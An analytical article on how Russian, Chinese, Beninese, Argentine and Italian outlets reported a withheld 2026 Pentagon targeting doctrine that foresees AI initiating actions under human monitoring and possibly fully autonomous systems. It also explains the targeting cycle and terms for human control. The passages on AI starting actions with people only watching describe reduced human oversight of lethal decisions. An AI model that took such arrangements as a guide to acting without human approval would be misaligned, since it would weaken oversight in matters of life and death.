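# How the foreign press reported the Pentagon's revised AI targeting doctrine of 2026, and what the doctrine says about human control

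## How the United States chooses military targets, and what was reported in June 2026

Joint targeting doctrine is the guidance that the US armed services share for finding, choosing, attacking and assessing targets. It is set out in a manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, which staff officers prepare under the direction of the country's most senior military officer. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised version that foresees a larger role for artificial intelligence. The news agency Bloomberg reported on the revision on 25 June. Within four days news sites in Russia, Benin, Argentina and Italy had repeated the story, some with headlines saying that AI would now choose what American forces strike, or carry out the attacks.

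Those headlines use everyday words such as "choosing" and "attack" for a procedure in which many people make separate decisions at different times. The 2018 edition of the manual is public and describes the procedure in detail. It is a good guide to how targeting works, but it is unclear whether another edition came out between 2018 and April 2026, so some differences between the 2018 text and the revision may predate the revision.

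### What doctrine is, and what it is not

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a suitable response to each. A target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that planners are considering for "possible engagement or action". It can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organization or something virtual, and it counts as a target before anyone has decided to attack it. The response can be a bomb, but it can also be messages to the local population, talks with a group's leaders or an operation in cyberspace. A program that "selects targets" in this sense may therefore only add an entry to a list of candidates.

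Doctrine tells commanders and their staffs how to do such work, but changing it does not change what any weapon can do. Commanders follow doctrine "except when, in the judgment of the commander, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise", and it overrides the manuals of the individual services where the two conflict. The Joint Targeting School (2026) in Virginia Beach runs a ten-day course of "doctrinally based" instruction for American and allied personnel.

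A policy directive, by contrast, sets out what the Pentagon's leadership requires the department to do. The relevant one here is Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapon systems. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional site, it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force.

Rules of engagement are orders that state when and how military units may use force in a given operation. Commanders can make them stricter than the law requires.

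The law of war consists of treaties and custom that bind every party to a conflict, and the Pentagon cannot relax it through its own documents. Under the targeting manual, a target may not be attacked if doing so would violate either the law of war or the rules of engagement, even if destroying it would be useful.

### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle begins with a commander's aims and ends with the assessment of a strike. The Joint Chiefs divide it into six phases but say the order is not rigid, since staffs can work on several at once.

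The targeting process starts with the commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, turns direction from the president and the defense secretary into a statement of what the operation should achieve. The commander also sets priorities among kinds of targets, lists the actions that forces may take against them, and decides whether to delegate the authority to approve targets. At this stage, staff also decide how they will later measure success.

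Target development and prioritization, the second phase, is where most of the analysis happens. Analysts treat the adversary as a set of systems, such as an air defense network or a fuel industry, and work down from the system to its components, then to single targets and finally to parts of a target. For each they ask how critical it is (how soon its loss would hurt, how quickly the adversary could rebuild) and how vulnerable. The findings go into an electronic folder, and the entry moves through a series of lists:

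- Analysts first nominate an entity, and once they have developed the folder far enough it joins a list of candidates.
- A validation board, or a similar body, checks each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.
- Candidates that pass go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if some condition applies, for instance a ban on cluster munitions.
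- From these two lists the components of the force (air, land, sea and so on) nominate the targets they want engaged in a given period, and staff merge the nominations into one draft list in order of priority.

A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places. Intelligence agencies can also vet a proposed target when the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misidentified it. This vetting is optional, and the commander keeps the authority to strike even if an agency has doubts.

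In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which part of the target, if damaged, would stop it from functioning. They choose a weapon or another tool to use against it, check that this is feasible, and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. A weapon that could destroy the target may still be ruled out because the target is in a country where US forces have no authority to use lethal means. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs write that where civilians may die, the decision to strike will "not be determined solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". They were referring to casualty estimates, not AI, but the sentence would apply equally to a program that scores targets. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the case goes up to the defense secretary or the president.

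In the fourth phase, planners present the draft list to the joint force commander, who approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes. This is the decision most like "choosing" in the ordinary sense. The components then assign aircraft, munitions and sensors and issue orders. The list often holds more targets than the available forces can reach, so planners draw a line where they expect resources to run out. Targets above the line may still not be attacked, and events may move a target from below the line to the top of the list.

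In the fifth phase, units plan their missions in detail and carry them out. They also have to check that the target still matters, that its reported location is accurate and that other friendly forces are out of the way. Combat assessment, the sixth phase, measures the damage to the target, the performance of the munitions and the harm to anything else. It can end in a recommendation to strike again, which sends staff back into the cycle.

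The manual includes an example from Afghanistan. In 2003 an American-led task force prioritized a target in the Sami Ghar mountains and marked it for a lethal strike. Intelligence staff used intercepts, human sources and imagery to follow it until they had a pattern, while other teams warned civilians by radio to stay away from the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. After a collateral damage assessment, the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to engage. According to a later assessment, the strike killed eight of the enemy. That same evening a drone detected about 25 Taliban fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and staff used the sighting to plan further attacks. Although the task force had chosen its target well before that night, the crew still had to identify it and wait for permission.

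### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

Most of this describes deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners know about in advance. Other targets turn up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. For these, the Joint Chiefs set out a faster sequence, called dynamic targeting, within the fifth phase.

To *find* is to detect a possible target. Staff then decide whether it needs quick action, can wait for the deliberate process, is not a target (in which case it can go onto the no-strike list), or is still unknown, in which case they continue to search with sensors. To *fix* it, operators concentrate sensors on it until they have a positive identification and a precise location, and they estimate how long the opportunity will last. To *track* it is to keep it in view. If they lose it, they generally have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

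In the fourth step, *target*, staff validate the object against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, resolve any restrictions, estimate collateral damage, weigh the options and obtain a decision to engage. In the *engage* step, the order goes to the selected aircraft, ship or unit, whose crew must receive and understand it. Identification continues during the attack in case something changes. The *assess* step is a first estimate of the result. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorize another attack at once.

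The Joint Chiefs apply the same general intelligence standards to both kinds of targeting, but they accept that analysts may know less about a fleeting target than about one they have studied for months. They also say that the crew of an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may be able to complete all the steps from that aircraft, with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

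For the most urgent cases, such as a mobile missile launcher, the commander decides in advance what counts as a time-sensitive target and how much risk to civilians and friendly forces is acceptable. The Joint Chiefs recommend making as many decisions as possible beforehand and giving authority to whichever headquarters best understands the situation. So even in 2018, a person had to approve the engagement, but some of the human judgment behind it could come long before the target appeared, often in terms that someone else had set days earlier.

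The Joint Chiefs also observe that the find, fix, track and assess steps depend mostly on sensors and surveillance, while the target and engage steps require more labor, forces and decisions. Software fits more easily into those first four steps. The 2018 edition already had an appendix on "targeting automation".

### Terms for human control, and for news coverage

Three terms recur in the argument over how much of this work a machine may do. *Human in the loop* means that a person starts or approves each action. *Human monitoring* means that the machine starts the action and a person watches. If that person can also stop the action, the arrangement is often called "human on the loop". In US policy, an *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that can select and engage targets, once activated, without further action by an operator.

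The foreign accounts say the revised doctrine allows a move from the first arrangement toward the second. Neither term specifies the action, which could be turning a sensor toward a suspicious truck or firing a missile at it. The third term is also unclear. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) begins with the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A reporter on a deadline could confuse these ideas without noticing.

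Media scholars call a reporter's choice of which facts to put in the headline *framing*. The definition comes from *Framing*, a 1993 journal article by the political communication scholar Robert Entman. In the passage quoted by Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, to frame is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more prominent, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. A frame need not contain anything false. A headline about machines starting attacks and one about officers keeping control can both rest on true statements from the same report, yet leave readers with opposite ideas of what happened.

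### From the approval in April to the headlines in June

The doctrine's approval date, April 2026, comes from outlets that relayed Bloomberg's report. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), in Benin's La Nouvelle Tribune, gives that date and describes the doctrine as an internal document that the Pentagon had not officially published. *L'AI entra in guerra*, in Italy's Punto Informatico, also gives April. Bloomberg published its article on 25 June, and that evening the market news service Newsquawk ran a flash, *US Pentagon sees a broader role of AI for setting military targets*.

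Four foreign reports appeared within nine hours on 26 June. The Russian site Life.ru published the first at 04:40 GMT, *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), or "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars". The Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik followed with *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a milder headline about the Pentagon allowing AI a greater role in selecting future targets. Amoussou's article came next, and then *El pentágono está un paso más cerca de Skynet* (2026), or "The Pentagon is one step closer to Skynet", from Argentina's RedUSERS. Skynet is the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Punto Informatico published its report on 29 June, with a headline about the Pentagon handing attacks over to algorithms.

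The five reports are not all independent. Life.ru, Amoussou and Punto Informatico all name Bloomberg as their source, and Sputnik credits "Western media" quoting internal Pentagon documents. Where the reports agree, they may be repeating the same article.

The label "the June 2026 doctrine" refers to the month of Bloomberg's report. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI and to produce an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The Pentagon had approved the doctrine at least five weeks before that order, though the June label could easily suggest that the doctrine resulted from it. According to Amoussou, a representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision came out of several years of work.

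The reports also came during a public argument over AI in the US war on Iran, which had begun on 28 February. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) described how American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war to combine intelligence, identify priority targets and help choose weapons. CNN reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". A bill called the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* had been before the Senate since 8 June.

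## What is known of the revised doctrine's wording

Nobody outside the US government has published the revised doctrine, so its known wording comes from the passages Bloomberg printed. The wording below is taken from outlets that retold Bloomberg's article rather than from the article itself. The four foreign reports of 26 June give it in Russian, Chinese, French and Spanish. The English phrases come from a weaker source, *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a blog post for a software development company that quotes several of them.

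The quoted phrases closely match the foreign translations, so they are probably accurate. The rest of the post deserves less trust. For example, Wondrasek writes that the doctrine gives human monitors "veto authority" over attacks, a claim that appears in none of the four June reports. The post's description of a monitor's daily work comes partly from an essay by Craig Douglas Albert in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on military affairs.

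### Machines that start actions

The best-documented passage concerns who starts an action. In English it includes the phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which Wondrasek describes as an evolution from today's "human in the loop" systems. Life.ru, Sputnik and Amoussou all report that a person starts the action at present and that an AI system might do so in future. RedUSERS omits the passage. Sputnik puts the description of the present arrangement in quotation marks, which suggests that Bloomberg quoted that part too.

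The three versions differ on what the person does after the machine has started. In Life.ru's version the person observes, and in Amoussou's a responsible officer supervises. In Sputnik's, the AI acts under human "control", which is much stronger than "monitoring" and changes the meaning of the passage. The Chinese text may have passed through Russian, where *kontrol* can mean checking on something as well as commanding it. If the English phrase is right, Life.ru's version is the closest.

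Only Amoussou writes that the machine would start only "certain steps" of the targeting process. The drafters may well have meant that, but the English phrase has no such limit, and no account gives the sentence before or after it.

The phrase also has no verb, so it doesn't show whether the drafters were authorizing this kind of system or only expecting it. Life.ru uses a verb that can mean "allow" or "admit the possibility of". Amoussou writes that the text "envisages" these systems, and Sputnik writes that the new principles envisage the possibility of a transition to them. As far as outsiders can tell, the reporters or translators chose these verbs.

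### Fully autonomous systems

RedUSERS and Life.ru quote another sentence, about full autonomy, which Sputnik gives without quotation marks. Translated back into English, it reads roughly: the speed of future combat and our adversaries' advances in AI may require the joint force to adopt fully autonomous systems. Wondrasek does not quote this sentence, so its exact English wording can only be inferred.

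The inference is fairly safe. All three translations have the same two causes, the same "fully autonomous systems" and a verb form equivalent to "may require". Sputnik kept "our adversaries", which makes no sense in a Russian agency's own voice, so its writer was following an American sentence. The differences are small. RedUSERS has "joint forces" where Life.ru has "armed forces", and RedUSERS is probably nearer the original, because "joint force" is the Pentagon's standard expression. RedUSERS also says that the forces "adopt" the systems, rather than begin to use them as in the other two.

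None of the three translations contains the word "weapons". US policy defines "autonomous weapon system", but "fully autonomous systems" could also cover software that finds and tracks targets, or uncrewed aircraft used only for surveillance. No account says whether the drafters defined "fully autonomous systems".

It is also unclear how this sentence relates to the passage about machines that start actions. Life.ru joins the two, giving the speed of combat and the progress of rivals as the reasons for moving to AI that acts under observation. But a system that a person watches is not obviously the same as a fully autonomous one. The drafters may have been describing two stages of one development or using the terms loosely. Or a journalist may have put together two passages from different chapters.

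### Faster attacks, and warnings about software

According to RedUSERS, the doctrine's drafters expect AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it, and therefore to shorten operations. Wondrasek quotes the phrase "increase the tempo of operations". Faster operations are not necessarily shorter, so RedUSERS's Spanish reference to duration may be a translation error. Amoussou has a milder version, in which AI could speed up the handling of information and the preparation of operations, with decisions still under the authority of military commanders. On that reading, the time is saved before the decision to attack, whereas the other two accounts describe a gain that extends to the attack itself.

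Of the four June reports, only RedUSERS describes the doctrine's warnings. It reports that the drafters recognize a serious moral and legal dilemma in the use of AI, which matches Wondrasek's quotation, "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". In RedUSERS, the dilemma leads to a demand for clear guidelines, while Wondrasek complains that the doctrine supplies no ethical guidelines. Both could be right, since the doctrine may call for guidelines that others have yet to write.

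The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", in Wondrasek's English wording. RedUSERS paraphrases this as a warning not to trust too much in information from AI that no person has supervised. The warning concerns staff who accept AI output unchecked. It applies to a wrong entry on a target list as much as to a weapon, and it does not establish who must approve an attack.

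Only RedUSERS includes the statement, which it presents as a quotation, that automation is no replacement for human thinking and "proactive communications". The mention of communications makes the line sound like practical advice to staff who share targeting software and might stop talking to one another. The line may not be new, since it could have come from the 2018 edition's appendix on automation.

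Wondrasek reports that the revision contains provisions on civilian harm mitigation, the Pentagon's term for measures to reduce harm to civilians. Wondrasek adds that the provisions came only weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed 120 children. The timing does not show that the strike prompted the provisions. RedUSERS, which also mentions the school, notes that the document does not specify whether its drafters considered any such incident.

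| Reported passage | Life.ru | Sputnik | Amoussou | RedUSERS | Wondrasek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI starts actions while a person monitors | paraphrase | quotation | paraphrase | none | quotation |
| Fully autonomous systems may become necessary | quotation | close paraphrase | none | quotation | none |
| AI saves time | none | none | paraphrase | paraphrase | part quotation |
| Moral and legal dilemmas | none | none | none | paraphrase | quotation |
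| Over-reliance on AI output | none | none | none | paraphrase | quotation |
| Automation does not replace human thinking | none | none | none | quotation | none |
| Civilian harm provisions | none | none | none | none | paraphrase |

### What officials said in response

Two officials, whom the foreign reports do not name, gave Bloomberg statements about the revision. These statements are not part of the doctrine, but some of the reports do not clearly distinguish the two.

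The statement about years of work came from the representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Sputnik quotes it at the greatest length, including a remark that the changes drew on lessons from a range of situations. Life.ru paraphrases much the same material. Amoussou adds that the document takes account of progress in AI, but this claim is missing from the other two versions and may be the reporter's own interpretation.

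The claim about years of work is plausible, though outsiders cannot check it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), a manual for the officers who write doctrine, sets a nominal schedule of 300 days for a revision, after an assessment period of no fixed length. The writing team has 90 of those days to produce a draft. The draft then goes to the armed services, the regional and functional commands and the National Guard Bureau, all of which can vote on disputed points. A reviewer can lodge a "critical" objection if the text might violate the law of war. The manual dates from November 2025, about five months before the approval, so much of the work on the targeting doctrine must have taken place under earlier rules. Still, if the Joint Staff followed a similar procedure, many offices had a chance to object to the AI passages.

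The other statement came from a defense official and concerned the tools that US forces have now. Amoussou quotes the official as saying that these tools "do not select and do not strike targets autonomously". Life.ru and Sputnik report the same, and both add that commanders keep control over decisions. In all three versions, the official denies only that the software selects or strikes targets on its own, so a program that proposes a target for an officer to accept would be consistent with the denial.

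RedUSERS instead reports that the department maintains that *current doctrine requires* humans to stay in charge of every decision and that AI cannot select or dictate attacks. This would be a more important claim because it would be about the rules, and the doctrine in force by late June was the revised one. Since three other reports differ from this account, RedUSERS probably turned a statement about existing tools into one about doctrine, though the official may have said both.

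The doctrine's own position on human control is also uncertain. Amoussou writes in the introduction that, according to the internal documents, humans control decisions to engage, and RedUSERS opens by saying that the Pentagon will keep human supervision in every case. Neither quotes the doctrine to support this. The closest quotation is from the defense official. The revised text may well contain such a rule, since the 2018 edition gave approval decisions to commanders, but the published excerpts do not include one.

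Hegseth's earlier assurance to senators was also about present practice. CNN's report on the testimony noted that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI before that stage. Neither Hegseth's statement nor the unnamed official's conflicts with a passage about what the armed forces may need later.

### Withheld, and probably not classified

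None of the four June reports calls the doctrine classified. Some use the word "internal", which could describe either a secret document or one that the Pentagon just keeps off its public website.

Official papers make the second possibility more likely. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, joint publications can be unclassified, classified or "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but can be shared only with certain people. Writers are to put secret material in a separate appendix whenever possible, so that the rest can circulate on the department's unclassified network. That network has an online library of publications that the public may not see, which opens only with a government access card.

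The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, links to the targeting manual in that library. According to the chart's legend, publications with classified appendices have no links, nor do controlled ones available only on the secret network. So in early 2025 the targeting manual was neither public nor secret, and it apparently had no classified appendix. The chart predates the revision's approval by more than a year, and the Joint Staff could have changed the manual's status since then.

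Wondrasek and Amoussou both describe the approval as quiet or discreet, which is accurate, but the Joint Staff seems to handle most of its doctrine this way. A 28 July 2026 copy of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page offers the public one joint publication, the general volume *Joint Warfighting*, and refers readers to the card-only library for the full list. The targeting manual's absence from the page is weak evidence that anyone was trying to hide the AI passages in particular.

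That July page also shows no release in the month after Bloomberg's report. On 8 September Wondrasek wrote that the revised text was still unreleased and the 2018 edition was the only public one. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has released any part of the revised text since then.

The closest thing to public evidence of the revised wording is in the Air Force's own doctrine. On 1 May 2026 the service released a new version of its targeting publication, which the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) summarizes in a few lines. The new version incorporates updates from the joint manual, including 50 revised definitions, along with recent changes to dynamic targeting. It also adds requirements on civilian harm mitigation, which lends some support to Wondrasek's report of similar material in the joint doctrine. The summary does not mention AI, although one on the same page, of a publication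 about weapons of mass destruction, does. Such a brief summary could easily have left it out. *Doctrine Quarterly* also does not specify which edition of the joint manual the Air Force used. It could have been the previous one, because the two approvals were only weeks apart.

### The missing pages

The accounts agree so well that much of what Bloomberg quoted can be recovered from them, but they don't show what Bloomberg left out. The English phrases that Wondrasek quotes total about thirty words, and a journalist had reason to pick the ones that would interest readers most. A neighboring sentence might restrict "actions" to the movement of sensors, require the defense secretary's approval before any unit uses such a system, or extend the passage to weapons. The excerpts give no reason to favor one of these possibilities over the others.

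No account gives the location of the AI passages within the doctrine, which would help a good deal in interpreting them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that joint doctrine reflects best practice "based on extant capabilities", meaning what US forces can already do. According to the defense official, that does not include AI that selects and strikes on its own. But the November 2025 manual also introduced "futures chapters", in which writers can set out emerging practices and possible future challenges. Sentences about what the speed of future combat may require would fit in such a chapter, separate from the procedures that staff are meant to follow today. The revised doctrine may not have a futures chapter, though, because the revision was already well under way in November 2025.

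## How five foreign outlets reported it

All five foreign reports are short. Life.ru's has about 140 words and Amoussou's, the longest, has a little over 400, so each leaves out much of what Bloomberg quoted. They leave out different things, and their headlines use very different verbs.

Bloomberg's headline is a fair baseline for comparing the foreign reports. Life.ru and Punto Informatico both link to the Bloomberg article, and the link contains the words "pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets". Such links usually copy the headline, and Newsquawk's flash that evening used almost the same words. "Sees" is a cautious verb, closer to "expects" than to "orders". A "broader role" leaves room for people to do the rest, and the headline doesn't mention attacks.

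### Life.ru on choosing targets

Life.ru's headline says the Pentagon "доверит ИИ выбор целей" ("will entrust AI with choosing targets"). The Russian verb is in the perfective future, used for a single act that the writer expects to be completed, and the headline attaches no conditions to it. The headline also says AI will choose the targets, rather than have a broader role in choosing them. But the future tense and the closing words, "in future wars", make clear that the headline is not claiming AI chooses targets for the US military today.

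The first paragraph is milder. It says AI will get "более важную роль" ("a more important role") in selecting targets, which is close to Bloomberg's wording.

The second paragraph has the passage about machines starting actions while a person observes. Two details in it seem to support the headline. Sputnik and Amoussou both write that a human currently *starts* each action, whereas Life.ru writes that "решение всегда принимает оператор" ("the operator always takes the decision"). Starting an action is different from deciding on it, and a reader who learns that the operator decides now will assume that the machine will decide later. Life.ru also calls the move to the new systems "эту необходимость" ("this necessity"), although two sentences earlier the new principles only allowed for such a move.

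The sentence about fully autonomous systems follows in bold type and includes the words "могут потребовать" ("may require"). It is the most prominent sentence in the body of the article, and it is more tentative than the headline. It is also about a different subject, since it doesn't mention the choice of targets.

Life.ru's article ends with the two official statements. According to the defense official, commanders keep "полный контроль над каждым решением" ("full control over every decision"). Sputnik quotes the same official directly as saying that commanders keep control over all decisions, without the word "full". Life.ru's version of the Pentagon's assurance is, if anything, stronger, and the writer adds no comment casting doubt on it.

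A notice at the top of the page states that the site operates with financial support from Russia's ministry of digital development. The article beneath the headline is a fairly accurate summary that includes both the human observer and the official denial, and nothing on the page indicates that the ministry influenced the headline or the article.

The rest of the Life.ru page is less neutral. Below the official's assurance, a forecast about future wars, the site links to a report on a test of the American "Golden Dome" missile defense system and summarizes another about existing laser and microwave weapons at the White Sands range in New Mexico. The summary is about twice as long as the assurance. It gives the power of three anti-drone systems in kilowatts and calls Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the "army minister".

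Life.ru leaves out the doctrine's warnings and the April approval date. Its link preview text, which messaging apps and social networks typically show under the headline, contains only the first paragraph. Readers who see only the preview learn about AI's larger role but not about the observer or the denial.

### Punto Informatico on attacks

Three days later, the Italian technology site Punto Informatico went further with the headline "L'AI entra in guerra: il Pentagono affida agli algoritmi gli attacchi" ("AI goes to war: the Pentagon entrusts attacks to algorithms"). *Affidare* means much the same as the Russian verb in Life.ru's headline, but here it is in the present tense. In the Italian headline the Pentagon also hands over the attacks themselves, whereas in Life.ru's it hands over the choice of targets.

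The summary under the headline repeats the claim, saying that the Pentagon has "just" rewritten the rules of modern war, "dando il via libera all'AI per ingaggiare il combattimento" ("giving AI the green light to engage in combat"). The article later makes clear that the approval was already about two months old. A subheading makes the claim a third time: "L'AI può avviare gli attacchi" ("AI can start attacks"). All three versions appear before the first mention of a human supervisor.

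Punto Informatico describes the passage about starting actions in only one sentence, under that subheading. It writes that the doctrine now provides for systems in which AI "prende direttamente l'iniziativa delle azioni" ("directly takes the initiative in actions"). The sentence doesn't use the word "attacks", and the Italian *azioni* is as broad as the English "actions", so it supports the subheading only if readers assume that the actions are attacks.

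The article's introduction encourages that assumption. The writer says "Finora la regola era rigida" ("until now the rule was strict"), meaning that AI could help analyze data but a soldier had to start every attack. Sputnik and Amoussou also mention existing rules, but in both accounts a human starts "actions", and neither describes the rules as strict. If the old rule was about attacks, a doctrine that "ribalta questa logica" ("overturns this logic") must be about attacks as well. The Italian writer therefore substituted attacks for actions twice, in describing both the old rule and the new doctrine. Whether the old rule existed is a separate question.

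The verb in "now provides for systems" is *prevede*, which commonly means either "provides for", as when a law *prevede* a penalty, or "predicts", as when a forecaster *prevede* rain. After "green light" and "overturns", a reader would naturally take it in the first sense, though the verb alone might be ambiguous.

Punto Informatico omits the sentence about fully autonomous systems, which is odd because that sentence would have best supported its headline. It is the only passage in the known wording that might describe machines acting with nobody watching. Perhaps the writer worked from a summary that lacked it. The sentence also contained the only "may" the article could have used. Without it, the article presents every provision of the doctrine as settled, whereas Life.ru at least prints a conditional sentence in bold.

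On other points it is more informative than Life.ru. It reports that the new systems are meant to "accelerare il ritmo delle operazioni" ("speed up the tempo of operations") and to minimize the time between spotting a target and "lo sparo" ("the shot"). The first phrase closely matches Wondrasek's English quotation about increasing the tempo of operations, so the doctrine probably refers to tempo, and RedUSERS is probably wrong that it refers to how long operations last.

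Punto Informatico writes that the document itself recognizes the risk of "una fiducia cieca negli algoritmi" ("blind trust in algorithms"), a more dramatic phrase than the "over-reliance" in Wondrasek's quotation. It adds in the same sentence that the new approach "raises profound moral and legal dilemmas". RedUSERS and Wondrasek both attribute this remark to the doctrine's drafters, but in Punto Informatico it reads as the journalist's own criticism.

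Punto Informatico also reports the official assurance, but very skeptically. It writes that "ufficialmente" ("officially") the Pentagon "cerca di essere rassicurante" ("tries to be reassuring") and maintains that humans keep final control over life-and-death decisions, but that the boundary is more and more blurred. It doesn't mention that the official was describing the tools in use today, which turns the statement into a general promise that a journalist can more easily doubt.

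About half of the article covers subjects other than the doctrine. It says US forces used AI in the Iran war to analyze intelligence and simulate attack scenarios. It cites a January 2026 Pentagon strategy for military dominance through AI, which requires the department to be able to field new models within 30 days of their commercial release, and it lists contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Palantir. It also reports that the UN wants a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and that on 2 June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which would put the use of AI in strike decisions under strict congressional control and keep AI out of nuclear launches. The article ends by doubting that the Trump administration will pay attention to these opponents. None of the other four reports mentions any opponents.

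This background makes the doctrine look like one step in a deliberate campaign. That may be a fair reading of American policy in 2026, but it rests on the strategy and the contracts. The coverage omits the statement by the Joint Chiefs' representative that the revision took years, which would complicate that reading.

### Sputnik's version for Chinese readers

Sputnik published its Chinese report about two hours after Life.ru's. In the headline, it uses the label "媒体：" ("Media:") to attribute to other outlets the claim that the Pentagon "允许" ("allows") AI to play a greater role in choosing future military targets. Chinese verbs have no tense, so only the word "future" places the event in time. Of the five headlines, this is the closest to Bloomberg's, except that allowing something goes further than expecting it. Sputnik corrects this in the first sentence of the report, where it writes that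 AI "未来可能" ("may in future") play a greater role.

Sputnik and Life.ru covered almost the same material in the same order: the machine that starts actions, the present arrangement, the speed of future war, the Joint Chiefs, and the defense official. Both left out the warnings and the approval date. They may have drawn on a common Russian summary, or both may have followed the order of Bloomberg's article. Sputnik probably did not copy Life.ru, because it quotes directly where Life.ru paraphrases.

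Near the end, Sputnik's Chinese text calls the Maven Smart System a "飞行控制平台" ("flight control platform"), which makes no sense for targeting software. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) had described it in March as a "digital mission control platform". The usual Russian term for mission control in spaceflight literally means "flight control", so the phrase may well have been translated from English into Russian and then into Chinese. The word for "monitoring" could have been translated the same way. This isn't proof, since Chinese space centers also use "flight control" in their names.

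The sentence with the mistake comes directly after the defense official's denial that the department's AI selects or attacks targets. In it, Sputnik cites earlier media reports that US forces had used Maven, running on Anthropic's Claude model, "来选择目标" ("to select targets") for operations against Iran. Sputnik does not point out the tension between the two statements, but few readers would miss it. Whether the statements really conflict depends on what "select" means. The page also links to an older Sputnik item on why the United States is developing AI tools for cyberwarfare against China.

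### Human control in Benin, Skynet in Argentina

Amoussou's headline in La Nouvelle Tribune is the most restrained after Sputnik's. It says the Pentagon revises its doctrine and "renforce la place de l'IA" ("strengthens the place of AI"), but it doesn't specify a task for AI.

The report begins with AI's larger role in designating targets. In the second sentence, Amoussou writes that the change "conserve toutefois le principe d'un contrôle humain" ("nevertheless keeps the principle of human control") over decisions to engage. Amoussou returns to this subject repeatedly, writing that a human supervises the steps that AI might start and that the chain of decision stays under military command. A subheading reads "Le Pentagone maintient le contrôle humain" ("The Pentagon maintains human control"), and the final words are "sous supervision humaine" ("under human supervision"). Punto Informatico's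 subheading, "AI can start attacks", gives the opposite impression, although both writers name the same Bloomberg article as their source.

Amoussou's subheading also claims more than its evidence supports, since the paragraph below it cites only the official's assurance about existing tools. Omitting the sentence about fully autonomous systems helps this version as much as it weakens the Italian one, because that sentence is the hardest to reconcile with a principle of human control.

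For background, Amoussou chose Thunderforge, a project launched in March 2025 to bring more AI into military planning. It combines intelligence with data from battlefield sensors, and Amoussou stresses that commanders keep the final authority over weapons. The Italian report instead gives a war and a drive for dominance as background. Amoussou also writes that AI may take a larger part in the "traitement" of targets. The word normally means "processing" or "handling", but French soldiers also use *traiter* as a euphemism for striking a target, so some readers of this report, the mildest of the five, could take the word as a reference to attacks.

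Like Life.ru's, the text for link previews cuts the article short. It breaks off two letters into the clause about human control.

RedUSERS, an Argentine technology site, has the most alarming headline, but its article is in some ways the most careful. The headline puts the Pentagon "un paso más cerca de Skynet" ("one step closer to Skynet"), and the body never mentions Skynet. The standfirst is much calmer, saying that out of necessity the United States and its allies "podrían tener que adoptar" ("might have to adopt") automated systems for choosing targets. Life.ru's headline makes roughly the same claim without the "might". RedUSERS seems to have derived the claim from the sentence about fully autonomous systems, which both outlets print in bold but which does not mention targets.

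RedUSERS is also the only one of the five to explain what targeting involves. It says planners have to identify targets, assess the circumstances and choose a course of action, and that they consider possible civilian casualties. This is a decent summary of the targeting cycle, but the reference to allies is more doubtful. It could come from a misreading of "joint", which in American usage refers to several services of one country, though allied officers do train in US targeting methods.

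This report gives the document's warnings more space than any of the others does. The writer sums up the doctrine in a line of mock Pentagon speech: "puede que automaticemos, sería beneficioso, pero peligroso, tengamos mucho cuidado" ("we may automate, it would be beneficial, but dangerous, let's be very careful"). The joke keeps both the "may" and the warnings, which no other report does.

RedUSERS omits the passage about machines that start actions while a person monitors. The omission is surprising in an article with a Skynet headline, since this passage most directly describes a machine acting first. Without it, readers learn about today's human decisions and about full autonomy, but not about the arrangement in between.

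RedUSERS doesn't name Bloomberg either. It writes about "one of the Pentagon's most recent documents" as if its writer had read it, and states what the document doesn't specify about the school strike in Iran. The writer had probably seen only a news report, and so couldn't have known what else the document contains. The death toll is also unreliable, since RedUSERS reports "hundreds" of children and Wondrasek gives 120. But RedUSERS is careful about the cause, and writes that nobody can determine whether an AI system was responsible.

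### What each report kept

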